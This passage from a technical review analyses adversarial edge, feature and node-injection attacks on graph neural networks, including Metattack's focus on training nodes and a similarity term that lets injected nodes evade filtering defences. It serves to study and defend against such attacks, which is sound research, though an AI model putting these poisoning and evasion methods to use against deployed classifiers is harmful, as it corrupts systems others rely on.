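A gradient-based attacker measures how a tiny change in an edge's weight affects the model's confidence in a node's class. If $n_1$ neighbours share the node's class and $n_2$ do not, strengthening a link to the other class lowers confidence at a rate of $n_1/(n_1+n_2)^2$, while weakening a link to the node's own class lowers it at a rate of $n_2/(n_1+n_2)^2$. With four neighbours in the node's class and one outside it, these rates are 0.16 and 0.04, so the gradient favours adding a cross-class edge.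 This preference holds only when most neighbours share the node's class, and the example leaves out the node's own features.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a GCN is a poor surrogate because averaging blurs the differences that an attacker wants to exploit. Averaging does tend to bring nodes' features closer together, but their theorem that no pair is further apart after enough averaging steps than at the start is false. Two nodes with identical features but different degrees start at distance zero and generally end up apart, because the GCN's weights depend on degree. A surrogate that also passes on the unaveraged features produced stronger attacks, which is some evidence that feature differences help an attacker find harmful edges.

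### The trace in the spectrum

Entezari and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of Nettack in the singular values of the adjacency matrix. A matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value measures the strength of one pattern. The strongest patterns in a citation network describe broad structure, such as large groups of papers that cite each other. Nettack's changes appeared mainly in the weak patterns.

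Adding a single edge barely changes the strong patterns, whether or not it joins papers on the same topic. If a strong pattern spreads evenly over 400 papers, each paper has an entry of 0.05 in the corresponding unit vector, so adding an edge between two of them changes the pattern's strength by about $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. An edge between papers in two separate groups changes it even less. Changes in the weak patterns are therefore consistent with cross-class edges but not specific to them.

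GCN-SVD, the defence based on this finding, rebuilds the adjacency matrix from only its strongest patterns. In tests by Jia and colleagues, its accuracy on Cora after Metattack was 61.9%, compared with 53.1% for an ordinary GCN. On the clean graph, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary GCN. The weak patterns it discards evidently contain many useful real edges as well as false ones.

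### Label homophily and feature similarity

A feature attack leaves label homophily unchanged, but it can make neighbours' features less alike. Many defences measure feature similarity because most labels are unknown.

The two measures move together if features encode labels. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) proves this with the same feature model as Zhu and colleagues. If the label signal has strength $p$, the squared distance between two nodes' features is 0 within a class and $2p^2$ between classes. The average distance from a node to its neighbours therefore rises when an attacker adds a cross-class edge or deletes a same-class one. The paper calls this average "smoothness", although it is larger when neighbours differ more. In the paper's experiments on real networks, the average rose as the attacker changed more edges.

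With actual words, similarity can fall without a comparable effect on the prediction. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define a node's homophily through features alone:

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}\left(\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\;X_u\right)$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours, $X_j$ is the feature vector of node $j$, and sim is usually the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for papers with no words in common.

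Suppose a target paper and its four neighbours each have 18 words. All five papers share six words, and the other 12 words in each paper appear in none of the others. The four neighbours have the same degree.

| Change | Feature homophily of the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Add a neighbour with 18 unrelated words | 0.44 |
| Delete one shared word from the target | 0.40 |

Deleting one word lowers feature homophily more than adding a completely unrelated neighbour does. But the deletion removes only one word of evidence, while the new neighbour adds 18 words that may all favour another topic. A fall in feature similarity is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it can help find false edges. It also cannot explain why edge attacks are stronger, since feature attacks can cause the same fall.

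### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

If false edges cause harm by linking dissimilar nodes, removing such edges should restore accuracy. GNNGuard does this during message passing. It compares the representations of linked nodes, reduces the weight of dissimilar neighbours and drops the least similar ones.

Ngo and colleagues tested it in their benchmark against PR-BCD, an attack that searches random blocks of possible edges to handle large graphs. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after a test-time change to one edge.

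| Network | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1% | 8.1% |
| Citeseer | 34.5% | 3.1% |
| Pubmed | 29.6% | 4.3% |

The figures for Cora barely changed when the attack came before training (32.8% and 8.9%). GNNGuard also removed most of the advantage of searching for damaging edge changes. Under the benchmark's simple baseline attack, which uses no gradients, GNNGuard misclassified 6.3% of the targeted nodes on Cora at test time, close to the 8.1% under PR-BCD.

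Larger attacks give a similar result. Jia and colleagues used Metattack to change 25% of the edges before training and tested GNN-Jaccard, Wu and colleagues' defence, which deletes edges between nodes with little feature overlap. The table gives accuracy.

| Network | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GNN-Jaccard, clean | GNN-Jaccard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7% | 53.1% | 82.7% | 75.3% |
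| Citeseer | 72.5% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| Pubmed | 85.7% | 46.1% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| Flickr | 56.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% | 74.9% |

On Pubmed, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost 40 percentage points and the defended model's by only two. The defence hardly changed accuracy on the clean citation networks, so most of the recovery must come from removing harmful edges. On the social network Flickr, however, deleting dissimilar edges improved accuracy by 18 points before any attack, so the high accuracy after the attack is weak evidence of how the attack worked.

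Jia and colleagues also tested whether it matters which edges a defender removes. They scored each edge by how much its removal would change a measure of complexity, computed from the graph, the features and groups found by clustering. After Metattack on Cora and Pubmed, removing the highest-scoring edges preserved or improved accuracy, removing the lowest-scoring edges reduced it substantially, and removing random edges fell in between. When the share of edges to remove was tuned on validation data, the method reached 83.0% accuracy on attacked Cora, close to the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph. A high score shows that an edge is influential, not that it joins nodes of different classes, so the experiment is more direct evidence that a limited set of edges causes the harm than it is for the role of homophily.

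A better test of homophily's role is to run the defence on networks that lack it. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Nettack attacked before training and could change as many edges as the target had. Under this attack, GNNGuard classified 58.3% of targets correctly on Cora, and the GCN 18.3%. On FB100, where edges within and between classes are about equally common, the attack cut GNNGuard's accuracy from 67.2% to 0.6% and the GCN's to zero. GNNGuard apparently could not use similarity to distinguish the false edges from the real ones.

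Low misclassification rates can also overstate how well a defence works. On Chameleon, a heterophilous network in the benchmark, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack changed any prediction. Ngo and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to GNNGuard's filter, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adapted attacks undo much of the protection such defences offer.

### Protecting a node's own features

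Another way to test the explanation is to keep all the edges but stop neighbours from overwhelming a node's own features. An ordinary average gives a node with four neighbours only 20% of the weight in its own representation. Zhu and colleagues consider a layer that sets this weight, $\alpha$, separately:

$$\left((1-\alpha)\bar{A}+\alpha I\right)XW$$

The matrix $\bar{A}$ averages over neighbours only, and $I$ leaves each node's features unchanged. On homophilous graphs in a simplified setting, raising $\alpha$ above its value in the ordinary average provably reduces the harm from an effective edge change.

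Several existing GNNs handle a node's own features separately in some form. Under the same Nettack attack on Cora, they outperformed the GCN by widely varying amounts.

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2% | 21.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| CPGNN | 81.7% | 47.2% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| Features only | 64.4% | 64.4% |

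These models differ from the GCN in other ways too, so the separate weight may not explain all of the improvement. The pattern still fits an attack that works by mixing in the wrong neighbours. None of the GNNs in the table matched the features-only network after the attack.

The protection probably makes feature attacks stronger, which may be partly why such a design narrows the gap between edge and feature attacks. If $\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for a node with four neighbours, a change to the node's own words has 2.5 times as much effect in that layer. Zhu and colleagues left the features unchanged in their attacks, so their results do not show how much stronger feature attacks become.

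### Injected nodes

An ordinary edge attack can only bring in features that some node already has. Node injection removes this limit because the attacker also chooses the new nodes' features.

Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed linear GNN, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack on existing edges and features, with an equal or smaller budget. Their proof replaces each false edge between a target $u$ and an existing node $v$ with a new node $w$, which is linked to both and has features that produce the same effect on $u$. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more harm. However, the budgets are not directly comparable, because one unit covers either a single edge or a new node with several edges and freely chosen features.

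Adjusting the injected node's features to do more harm also makes the attack easier to detect. Each step that increases the harm usually makes these features less similar to the target node's, and never makes them more similar. If features encode labels, a filter that removes edges between sufficiently dissimilar nodes can make the injection attack no more harmful than the edge attack it replaced.

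To get past such filters, Chen, Yang and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that rewards similarity between injected nodes and their neighbours. They tested five injection methods with and without this term, at test time and without knowing the victim model. The table gives the accuracy on Cora of the best similarity-based defence, which scored 85.7% before the attack.

| Injection method | Without the similarity term | With the similarity term |
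|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% |
| MetaGIA | 83.6% | 49.3% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% |

Averaged over all the models in the study, including undefended ones, the ordinary attacks lowered accuracy on Cora from 84.7% to between 60% and 67%. But they failed against the best filter because their edges were easy to distinguish. With the similarity term added, every attack method lowered that defence's accuracy below 61.8%, the accuracy of a network that uses only node features.

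These results only partly support the homophily explanation. Giving the similarity term more weight somewhat reduced the attack's harm to an undefended GCN, so dissimilar neighbours do make an attack stronger. Liu and colleagues report that limiting the fall in label homophily also made attacks on existing edges less effective. But an attacker can still do great damage with neighbours that look fairly similar to the target. The explanation cannot be tested with label homophily here, because an injected node has no true label.

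### When changing edges helps

Researchers also change edges before training to improve a GNN, which is a form of data augmentation. Changing edges can help or harm because it alters the vote among a node's neighbours. For example, if a node has four neighbours in its own class and one in another, the correct class has 80% of the vote.

| Change | Vote for the correct class |
|---|---|
| Add a neighbour from another class | 67% |
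| Remove a neighbour from the same class | 75% |
| Add a neighbour from the same class | 83% |
| Remove the neighbour from another class | 100% |

In the theorem for homophilous graphs, adding a same-class edge raises the margin by exactly as much as adding a comparable cross-class edge lowers it. Removing an edge has the opposite effect to adding it. An edge change can therefore be an attack or an improvement, depending on whether the edge is added or removed and whether its two nodes share a class.

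The effect of randomly changing edges depends on how useful the original edges are. When Jia and colleagues randomly added and removed edges with a budget of 25%, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 77.6% on Cora but rose from 56.2% to 62.8% on Flickr. Removing edges with high complexity scores from the clean Flickr graph raised accuracy to 76.3%, which Jia and colleagues attribute to noisy or redundant edges in the original network. The random changes could have helped for the same reason, since altering edges that already reduce accuracy does little harm and may remove some of them.

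Choosing which edges to add is harder for a defender augmenting the graph than for an attacker. A defender who wants to add only same-class edges has to guess the labels of most nodes, and a wrong guess adds an edge between classes, which is the kind an attacker would choose. The attacker needs only a few nodes that the model confidently places in another class, and Cora usually has thousands of them.

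## Training-time attacks and the mismatch between training and test nodes

In the tests by Jia and colleagues, Metattack did much more damage than DICE's random changes. Falling homophily does not explain this difference, since both attacks mainly connect papers on different topics or separate papers on the same topic. Li and colleagues think the difference arises because the attacks change edges at different nodes. Metattack concentrates on the few labelled papers from which the model learns, while DICE spreads its changes over the whole graph.

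### Choosing edges before the weights exist

Before training, there are no weights from which to calculate what a changed edge does to a prediction. The attacker has to choose a graph, predict which weights the victim will learn from it, and judge the graph by the errors those weights make. This gives one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{A'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A',X)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A',X)\right)$$

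The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the labelled nodes on the attacked graph $A'$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the graph within the budget that maximizes the error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ of the resulting weights on the unlabelled nodes.

An exact solution would require training a separate model on every permitted graph. Li and colleagues use the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers, so even an attacker limited to changing one edge could produce about 3.1 million graphs.

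Metattack takes a shortcut by treating the edges as hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training starts, such as the size of each training step. Training moves the weights in many small steps, and each step depends on the graph, so Metattack can trace the effect of an edge through all the steps to the final error. The result, called a meta-gradient, has two parts:

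$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dA}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the edge's direct effect on the predictions with the weights fixed. The second is the edge's effect on the weights, and through them on every prediction. A false citation between two labelled papers can therefore make the model misclassify a distant test paper, even though a two-layer GCN with fixed weights would not pass the change that far.

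At each step, Metattack adds or removes the edge with the highest score, retrains its surrogate and recalculates the scores. The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test papers, so Metattack uses the surrogate's predictions instead. This weakens the attack very little. On Cora, with a budget of 10%, a GCN's accuracy was 71.6% after an attack that used predicted labels and 71.3% after one that used the true labels.

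Li and colleagues also ran Metattack without the second term. This reduced version lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 83.6% on the clean graph to 81.7%. Most of the damage on Cora therefore depends on the attacker's ability to anticipate training.

### Where Metattack changes edges

The two versions also changed edges in different places. Li and colleagues used 10% of the papers for training and counted where the changes fell. The table gives the counts for the full version of Metattack, where "test" means every paper outside the training set.

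| Budget | Joining two training papers | Joining a training and a test paper | Joining two test papers | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 238 | 2 | 76.4% |
| 10% | 60 | 442 | 3 | 71.6% |
| 20% | 79 | 919 | 15 | 60.3% |

At the 10% budget, only three of Metattack's 505 changes involved two test papers. Spreading the changes evenly would have produced about 409 such changes, and Metattack without the second term of the meta-gradient produced 433.

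Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, had already found the same pattern by comparing the number of changes in each part of Cora with the number of edges originally there. With a budget of 20% for the whole graph, Metattack made more changes among the training nodes than there were edges among them.

The average paper in this version of Cora has about 4.1 neighbours. At the 10% budget, Metattack changed about 2.3 edges per training paper and 0.2 per test paper. Most changes added edges between papers on different topics. If all of them had, the share of a paper's neighbours on its own topic would have fallen from 80% to about 52% for training papers, but only to about 77% for test papers.

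Many training papers thus become inconsistent samples, meaning their neighbourhoods no longer fit their labels. Suppose an attacker links several labelled papers on neural networks to papers on genetic algorithms. The GCN averages the words of linked papers, so words such as "mutation" and "crossover" now appear under the label "neural networks", and training adjusts the weights to fit. When the GCN later classifies a paper on genetic algorithms, those words count towards "neural networks". This happens even though the attacker has changed nothing in or near that paper, and its neighbourhood still fits its true label.

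### Li and colleagues' measure of the mismatch

To measure this difference, Li and colleagues define a node's "community feature" $\tilde{x}$ as the plain average of its own features and its neighbours' features. They then compare the distribution of this average among training nodes with its distribution among test nodes, separately for each class:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde{x}\mid y=c),\;p_{\text{test}}(\tilde{x}\mid y=c)\right)$$

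$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The measure should be close to zero on a clean graph with randomly chosen training nodes.

Their main theorem says that a fixed number of false edges creates a larger mismatch when the training set is smaller. It makes several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and every node has the same number of neighbours, $k$.
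- Each node's features come independently from a normal distribution. The two classes have different averages but the same spread.
- A share $h$ of each node's neighbours has its own label, and $h$ is at least 0.5.
- The attacker only adds edges between the classes, spreads them evenly and places both ends in the training set.

If the budget is a share $\Delta$ of all edges and the training set is a share $t$ of all nodes, each training node gains $\Delta k/t$ neighbours from the other class. Halving the training set doubles this number. The next table gives an example with $k=4$, $h=0.8$ and a budget of 5%. A node's own features count as part of its neighbourhood.

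| Training share | False neighbours per training node | Own class in training neighbourhoods | Own class in test neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 78% | 84% |
| 10% | 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 5% | 4 | 47% | 84% |

The theorem concerns the size of the mismatch and does not show that a larger mismatch causes more errors. In the 10% row, the training neighbourhoods of the two classes are 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures. The best boundary lies halfway between their averages, where it was before the attack, so with enough training data the model would classify test nodes as well as it would have without the attack. In the 5% row, the other class makes up most of each training neighbourhood, so the model learns the rule backwards and gets most test nodes wrong.

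A real attack can do harm before it reaches that point, in two ways that the theorem does not include. As the two averages move closer together, the boundary becomes harder to locate from few labelled nodes. An attacker can also change the neighbourhoods of one class more than those of another, which moves the boundary.

Metattack also differs from the attack in the theorem. At the 5% budget on Cora, only 13 of Metattack's 253 changes joined two training papers. Nearly all the others had one end at a test paper, and the theorem assumes that the neighbourhoods of test papers are untouched.

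### Larger training sets

Li and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction by varying the training share on Cora with the budget fixed at 10%. They compared Metattack with an attack based on projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient without tracing an edge's effect on the weights. PGD's objective here was to raise the error on the labelled papers. The density columns of the table show how heavily Metattack changed each part of the graph. Density is a part's share of the changes divided by its share of the original edges, so 1 means the part was changed in proportion to its original edges.

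| Training share | Clean | After PGD | After Metattack | Metattack's density, two training papers | Metattack's density, two test papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 11.9 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 87.0% | 84.6% | 81.3% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 83.1% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 81.9% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 93.5% | 79.4% | 0.4 | 8.9 |

PGD kept attacking the training papers and became almost harmless once they made up half the graph. This fits the theorem, because the same number of false edges was spread over more training papers. Metattack switched to attacking the test papers when they became the smaller group, and its damage rose again.

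Li and colleagues treat both ends of the table as the same phenomenon, since concentrating changes on the smaller group increases the mismatch in either case. But the measure does not distinguish between two ways the damage arises. When the training set is small, the model learns a bad rule and applies it to mostly clean neighbourhoods. When the test set is small, the model learns a fairly good rule but applies it to corrupted neighbourhoods, much as in a test-time attack.

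### Removing the mismatch

The best evidence comes from experiments that remove the suspected cause. Zhan and Pei kept the attacked graph and the test papers the same, but trained the GCN on the validation papers, which are labelled papers normally set aside for tuning a model, instead of the training papers. The training and validation sets each contained 10% of the papers in Cora.

| Metattack budget | Trained on the usual papers | Trained on the validation papers |
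|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |

Every false edge was still in the graph, yet accuracy returned to within about three points of the 83.6% that Li and colleagues report for the clean graph. If the false edges had done most of their harm by corrupting the test papers' neighbourhoods, a different set of labels would have helped much less. As a defence, the swap works only if the attacker doesn't expect it. An attacker who expected it could place false edges around both groups, but would have to spread the same budget over twice as many papers.

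Li and colleagues made the false edges between training and test papers one-way, so that only one end received features from the other. The attack did more damage than the original on both Cora and Citeseer when only the training papers received features through these edges, and much less when only the test papers did.

The first result supports the mismatch explanation over one based on the total amount of corruption in the graph. A two-way false edge also makes the test paper's neighbourhood more mixed, and therefore a little more like the corrupted neighbourhoods the model learned from. The one-way version removes that effect, so it leaves a larger mismatch despite having less corruption.

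Li and colleagues also took two defences that remove or weaken edges between dissimilar nodes and restricted them to the edges around training papers. After Metattack with a 10% budget on Cora, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% for Wu and colleagues' defence and from 74.9% to 78.5% for GNNGuard. Li and colleagues conclude that cleaning the test papers' neighbourhoods does not help.

Part of the gain arises simply because a defence that examines fewer edges deletes fewer real ones. On the clean graph, the same restriction raised GNNGuard's accuracy by 4.1 points, slightly more than it did under attack. It raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' defence by 1.2 points on the clean graph and 2.9 under attack, so the location of the false edges seems to matter for that defence.

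Another defence from the same study trains on the test papers' neighbourhoods, because Metattack leaves them nearly clean. A network that uses only features first predicts labels for the test papers, and the GNN then trains on the most confident predictions. Like the swap to validation papers, this makes the training neighbourhoods resemble those of the papers the model will classify.

### Why random cross-class edges do less harm

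DICE chooses edges without regard to the training set, so when 10% of Cora's papers are used for training, about 81% of its changes involve two test papers. It makes training and test neighbourhoods more mixed by about the same amount. Spending a 10% edge budget entirely on random links between topics would lower the share of same-topic neighbours from 80% to about 73% in both groups. The model would learn from noisier neighbourhoods, but they would still resemble those of the test papers.

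If DICE is weak because of where it makes its changes, moving them closer to the training papers should make it stronger. Li and colleagues found that this strengthened DICE on Cora and Citeseer. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers, the training set is larger than the test set, so they concentrated the changes on the test papers instead, and DICE improved even more.

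Zhan and Pei tested a version of DICE that made 10% of its changes between training nodes and the other 90% between training nodes and the rest of the graph. At small budgets, it did little more damage than ordinary DICE. The difference grew with the budget, and at 50% the modified version caused a misclassification rate 56% higher. The location of the changed edges alone therefore probably cannot explain the whole gap between DICE and Metattack at the budgets most studies use.

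Li and colleagues tested two other versions of Metattack that help separate the effect of location from the effect of which edges are chosen. Both were designed to raise the error on the training papers, with a budget of 10% on Cora. One used the full meta-gradient, and the other left out the effect of edges on the weights.

| Version | Two training papers | Training and test paper | Two test papers | GCN accuracy |
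|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full meta-gradient | 73 | 432 | 1 | 73.4% |
| Without the effect on weights | 74 | 431 | 1 | 79.9% |

The two versions distributed their changes in almost the same proportions, but the first lowered accuracy by 10.2 points and the second by 3.6. The attacker's choice of which training papers to connect, and to what, seems to matter more here than the number of changes near the training set.

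A simple rule can find many of the harmful edges. Li and colleagues built an attack that uses no gradients. It considers only nodes with fewer neighbours than average and adds random edges between training nodes of different classes and between training and test nodes. On Citeseer, it did about as much damage as Metattack, and slightly more at low budgets. With a 10% budget, it took 0.12 seconds, while Metattack took 271 seconds. The attack is probably strong largely because it targets nodes with few neighbours, where a false edge makes up a larger share of the neighbourhood.

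### Why attackers add more edges than they remove

About 80% of Metattack's changes are additions. Li and colleagues explain this with a second theorem, which says that adding cross-class edges in the training set creates a larger mismatch than deleting the same number of same-class edges. In addition to the earlier assumptions, it requires

$$\frac{\Delta k}{t(k+1)}\le 1-\ln 2\approx 0.31\qquad\text{and}\qquad (2h-1)\,t>\Delta$$

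They expect both conditions to hold in most cases, because attackers make few changes and homophily is usually high. But the first condition fails in their main setting, a 10% training share and a 5% budget on Cora, where its left side is about 0.40. At a 10% budget, both conditions fail.

The proof also wrongly differentiates a logarithm as if its base were 2, in a formula that needs natural logarithms. The correct calculation divides the mismatch into two parts. The first comes from the average neighbourhood moving towards the other class, and is larger when cross-class edges are added than when edges are deleted, at least under the second condition. The second comes from noise, and is always larger for deletions because they leave fewer nodes in each average. Additions create the larger total mismatch only if the features of the two classes are far enough apart.

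The shift in the average probably contributes more to the harm. In the example with four neighbours and 80% homophily, adding two cross-class neighbours lowers the own-class share of a neighbourhood from 84% to 60%, while deleting two same-class neighbours lowers it to 73%.

Attacks may also add more edges than they remove because real graphs have few edges to remove. This version of Cora has 5,069 edges and about 3.1 million unconnected pairs of nodes. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues made an artificial graph of 300 nodes in two equal classes, with an edge between every pair of nodes in the same class and none between the classes. An attacker could delete 22,350 edges or add 22,500. Metattack still made 72% to 93% of its changes by adding edges, depending on the budget.

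The result rules out a shortage of edges as the only reason. But deletions are also unusually weak on this graph, because all of a node's neighbours belong to its own class. After some of its edges are deleted, its remaining neighbours still all belong to that class.

The preference for adding edges does not depend on training either. Chen and colleagues found that adding edges was also far more harmful than removing them when the model's weights were fixed. A false neighbour introduces contrary evidence during both training and classification.

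### When the model is already fixed

A model trained on a clean graph cannot have learned a bad rule from false edges. Li and colleagues show how much this matters by testing a fixed GCN and a retrained one on the same attacked graphs. They ran PGD on Cora with a 10% budget, once to raise the error on the training nodes and once to raise it on the other nodes. The GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was 83.6%.

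| PGD's changes | Fixed GCN | Retrained GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all touching training papers | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| Mostly joining two test papers | 81.9% | 83.6% |

Changing edges around the training papers did almost no harm until the model was retrained on the changes. Changing edges around the test papers slightly harmed the fixed model but not the retrained one. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' claim that a training-time attack can always do at least as much damage as a test-time attack by making the same changes. Retraining on the changes around the test papers apparently helped the model cope with them, although the difference is less than two points.

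The weak effect on the fixed model does not mean that test-time attacks are weak in general, because PGD used a loss that leads an attacker to use much of the budget on papers the model already gets wrong. PR-BCD, which was designed as a test-time attack, avoids the training nodes. With a 5% budget on Citeseer, 168 of its 183 changes joined two test nodes and none joined two training nodes.

Under Li and colleagues' definition, a test-time attack also creates a mismatch, because test neighbourhoods no longer resemble the clean ones used for training. But this explains very little about test-time attacks, since any successful one, on images as well as graphs, gives the model an input unlike those it learned to classify correctly. One false edge is enough because of the features it brings in and the weight they receive.

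Ngo and colleagues compared test-time and training-time attacks on single targets. For each target, they altered the graph, recorded the prediction of the model trained on the clean graph, and then trained a new model on the altered graph. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after Nettack changed one edge, averaged over the GCN and three other GNNs, all without defences.

| Network | GCN, test time | GCN, retrained | Four-model average, test time | Four-model average, retrained |
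|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6% | 33.5% | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| Citeseer | 28.1% | 36.4% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| Pubmed | 33.7% | 34.1% | 31.0% | 30.1% |

On Cora, the fixed GCN made almost 90% as many errors as the retrained one. Retraining made a larger difference on Citeseer and almost none on Pubmed. On ogbn-arxiv, the strongest attack that could run on a graph that large caused 36.7% of targets to be misclassified, with or without retraining.

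Even the increases on Cora and Citeseer may not come from a mismatch. The first model classifies all the targets correctly before the attack, but some only narrowly. A new model trained from different random starting weights would probably get some of these wrong without any attack. Retraining a model on the clean graph would show how many, but the procedure doesn't include this step.

Their results for RUNG, a defence that gives less weight to edges between very different nodes, suggest that such chance effects can be large. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages with 217,073 edges, one change by Nettack made the model misclassify 0.3% of targets at test time and 6.5% after retraining. Under the simple baseline attack, the figure rose from 2.1% to 11.3%. One edge among 217,073 seems unlikely to have noticeably changed the rule the model learned.

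The mismatch therefore explains much of the damage when an attacker changes hundreds of edges around a small training set, but little of the damage to a single target from one or a few edges. Direct comparisons with fixed weights, including the one in the Nettack paper, show that changing edges can do more harm than changing features even when training is unaffected.

### Poisoning features

An attacker can also create a mismatch by changing features. Li and colleagues' measure compares averages of features, which change when the words of a training paper change, even if every edge stays in place. Poisoning attacks on image classifiers work on the same principle, without any graph edges to change.

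Changing edges gives an attacker better control than changing words over whether training or test papers are disturbed. Suppose every paper has four neighbours and 10% of papers are in the training set. A changed word in a training paper enters the neighbourhood averages of that paper and its four neighbours. On average, 3.6 of those neighbours are test papers. Relative to the size of each group, the change shifts the training averages 3.5 times as much as the test averages. A false edge between a training paper and a test paper disturbs the training group nine times as much as the test group, and one between two training papers does not change the test averages.

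A false edge also brings in many words at once, but edges have that advantage at test time too. If the mismatch explanation is right, an attacker should also put the changes near the training papers, which would help with either kind of attack.

In a poisoning attack, changing features could have one advantage over changing edges. The weights for a word apply to every paper that contains it, so an attacker who reverses which topic the word indicates during training can affect many test papers at once. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of the 20 labelled papers on one topic and in none of the 20 on another. With 20 changes, the attacker can delete the word from those 10 papers and add it to 10 papers on the other topic, so that the labelled papers associate it with the wrong topic.

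However, message passing weakens this attack. If a paper has four neighbours, its own words make up only a fifth of its neighbourhood average, and the neighbours that should contain the word still do, so the attacker would have to alter the neighbours' words too. The model can also still learn the right topics from the papers' other words.

Experiments have not properly tested feature poisoning aimed at the training set. The features-only attacks by Wu and colleagues, which generally failed against a retrained GCN, targeted single papers. The version of Metattack that changes both edges and features could have poisoned the features of training papers wherever its meta-gradient favoured this, but it gained nothing from being able to change features, perhaps because it estimated the effects of those changes poorly.

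Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of five attacks, including Nettack and PR-BCD, both at test time and before training. Nettack was the strongest in both settings, as it was for edge attacks on the citation networks. This ranking does not show whether retraining increases the damage from feature changes, or whether it increases the damage from edge changes more.

In one of their results, feature attacks misled an average of 94.9% of low-degree targets and 11.9% of high-degree ones, so feature attacks are not always weak. At test time, the three strongest edge attacks misled an average of 88% of Cora targets with a single neighbour. The two figures cover different sets of targets, so they aren't evidence that feature attacks are stronger. But the classification of a paper with one neighbour depends heavily on the paper's own words, so edge attacks may have a much smaller advantage on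 such papers than they do on average across whole networks.

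## What the attacker knows and can change

To find a harmful change, an attacker has to predict how the model will respond. An attacker who has the model can calculate the response. Others have to estimate it from a model of their own, from the target model's outputs or from the graph alone. Edge and feature attacks may weaken by different amounts when the attacker knows less, so the advantage of edge attacks could depend on what the attacker knows.

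### Gradients for features and edges

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of the classification margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each input. For real-valued features, this rate is exact, and the attacker can use it directly by moving every feature slightly in the direction that reduces the margin, recalculating the gradient and repeating. Because each step is small, the gradient approximates the resulting change in the margin well enough to guide the attack.

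An edge has to jump from 0 to 1, and the gradient describes only the start of the jump. In the earlier example, a target and its two neighbours each score +1, and the attacker links the target to a paper that scores −1. If the new edge had a weight $t$ between 0 and 1, the target's average would be

$$\frac{3-t}{3+t}$$

At $t=0$ the average falls at a rate of 0.67, so the gradient predicts that the full edge will lower it by 0.67, but the true fall is 0.5. When a word in the target changes, the average changes linearly, so the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 0.017.

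More generally, if the average covers $n$ papers, the gradient overstates the effect of an added edge by a factor of $(n+1)/n$. It understates the effect of a removed edge, giving only $(n-1)/n$ of the true value. The errors are large for a paper with one neighbour and small for a paper with 20. In this example, they don't change which new neighbour looks most harmful to a given target, but they make added edges look too harmful compared with removed edges and changed words. In a real GCN, the ReLU and the degree weights cause further errors, which can also favour changing words, as they may have done in the combined version of Metattack.

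Binary word features, like edges, can only switch between 0 and 1. Mafi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing five word changes per target on Cora. An attack based on integrated gradients changed 13.0% of predictions, Nettack changed 19.5%, and their own ranking method changed 23.0%. The gradient attack used only three steps between 0 and 1, which may have been too few. Better search helps, but even 23.0% is far below the 79.6% of predictions that Chen and colleagues changed by adding one edge. Poor search is therefore unlikely to be the main reason word changes are weak.

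Gradients help an attacker much more when features are real-valued. On a version of Cora-ML with such features, Mafi and colleagues limited the total change over all papers to a Euclidean distance of 10. A single gradient step lowered the GCN's accuracy by 50.0 percentage points, and forty smaller steps lowered it by 76.2 points, from 85.5% to about 9%. On Pubmed, accuracy fell by 47.8 and 64.1 points, respectively.

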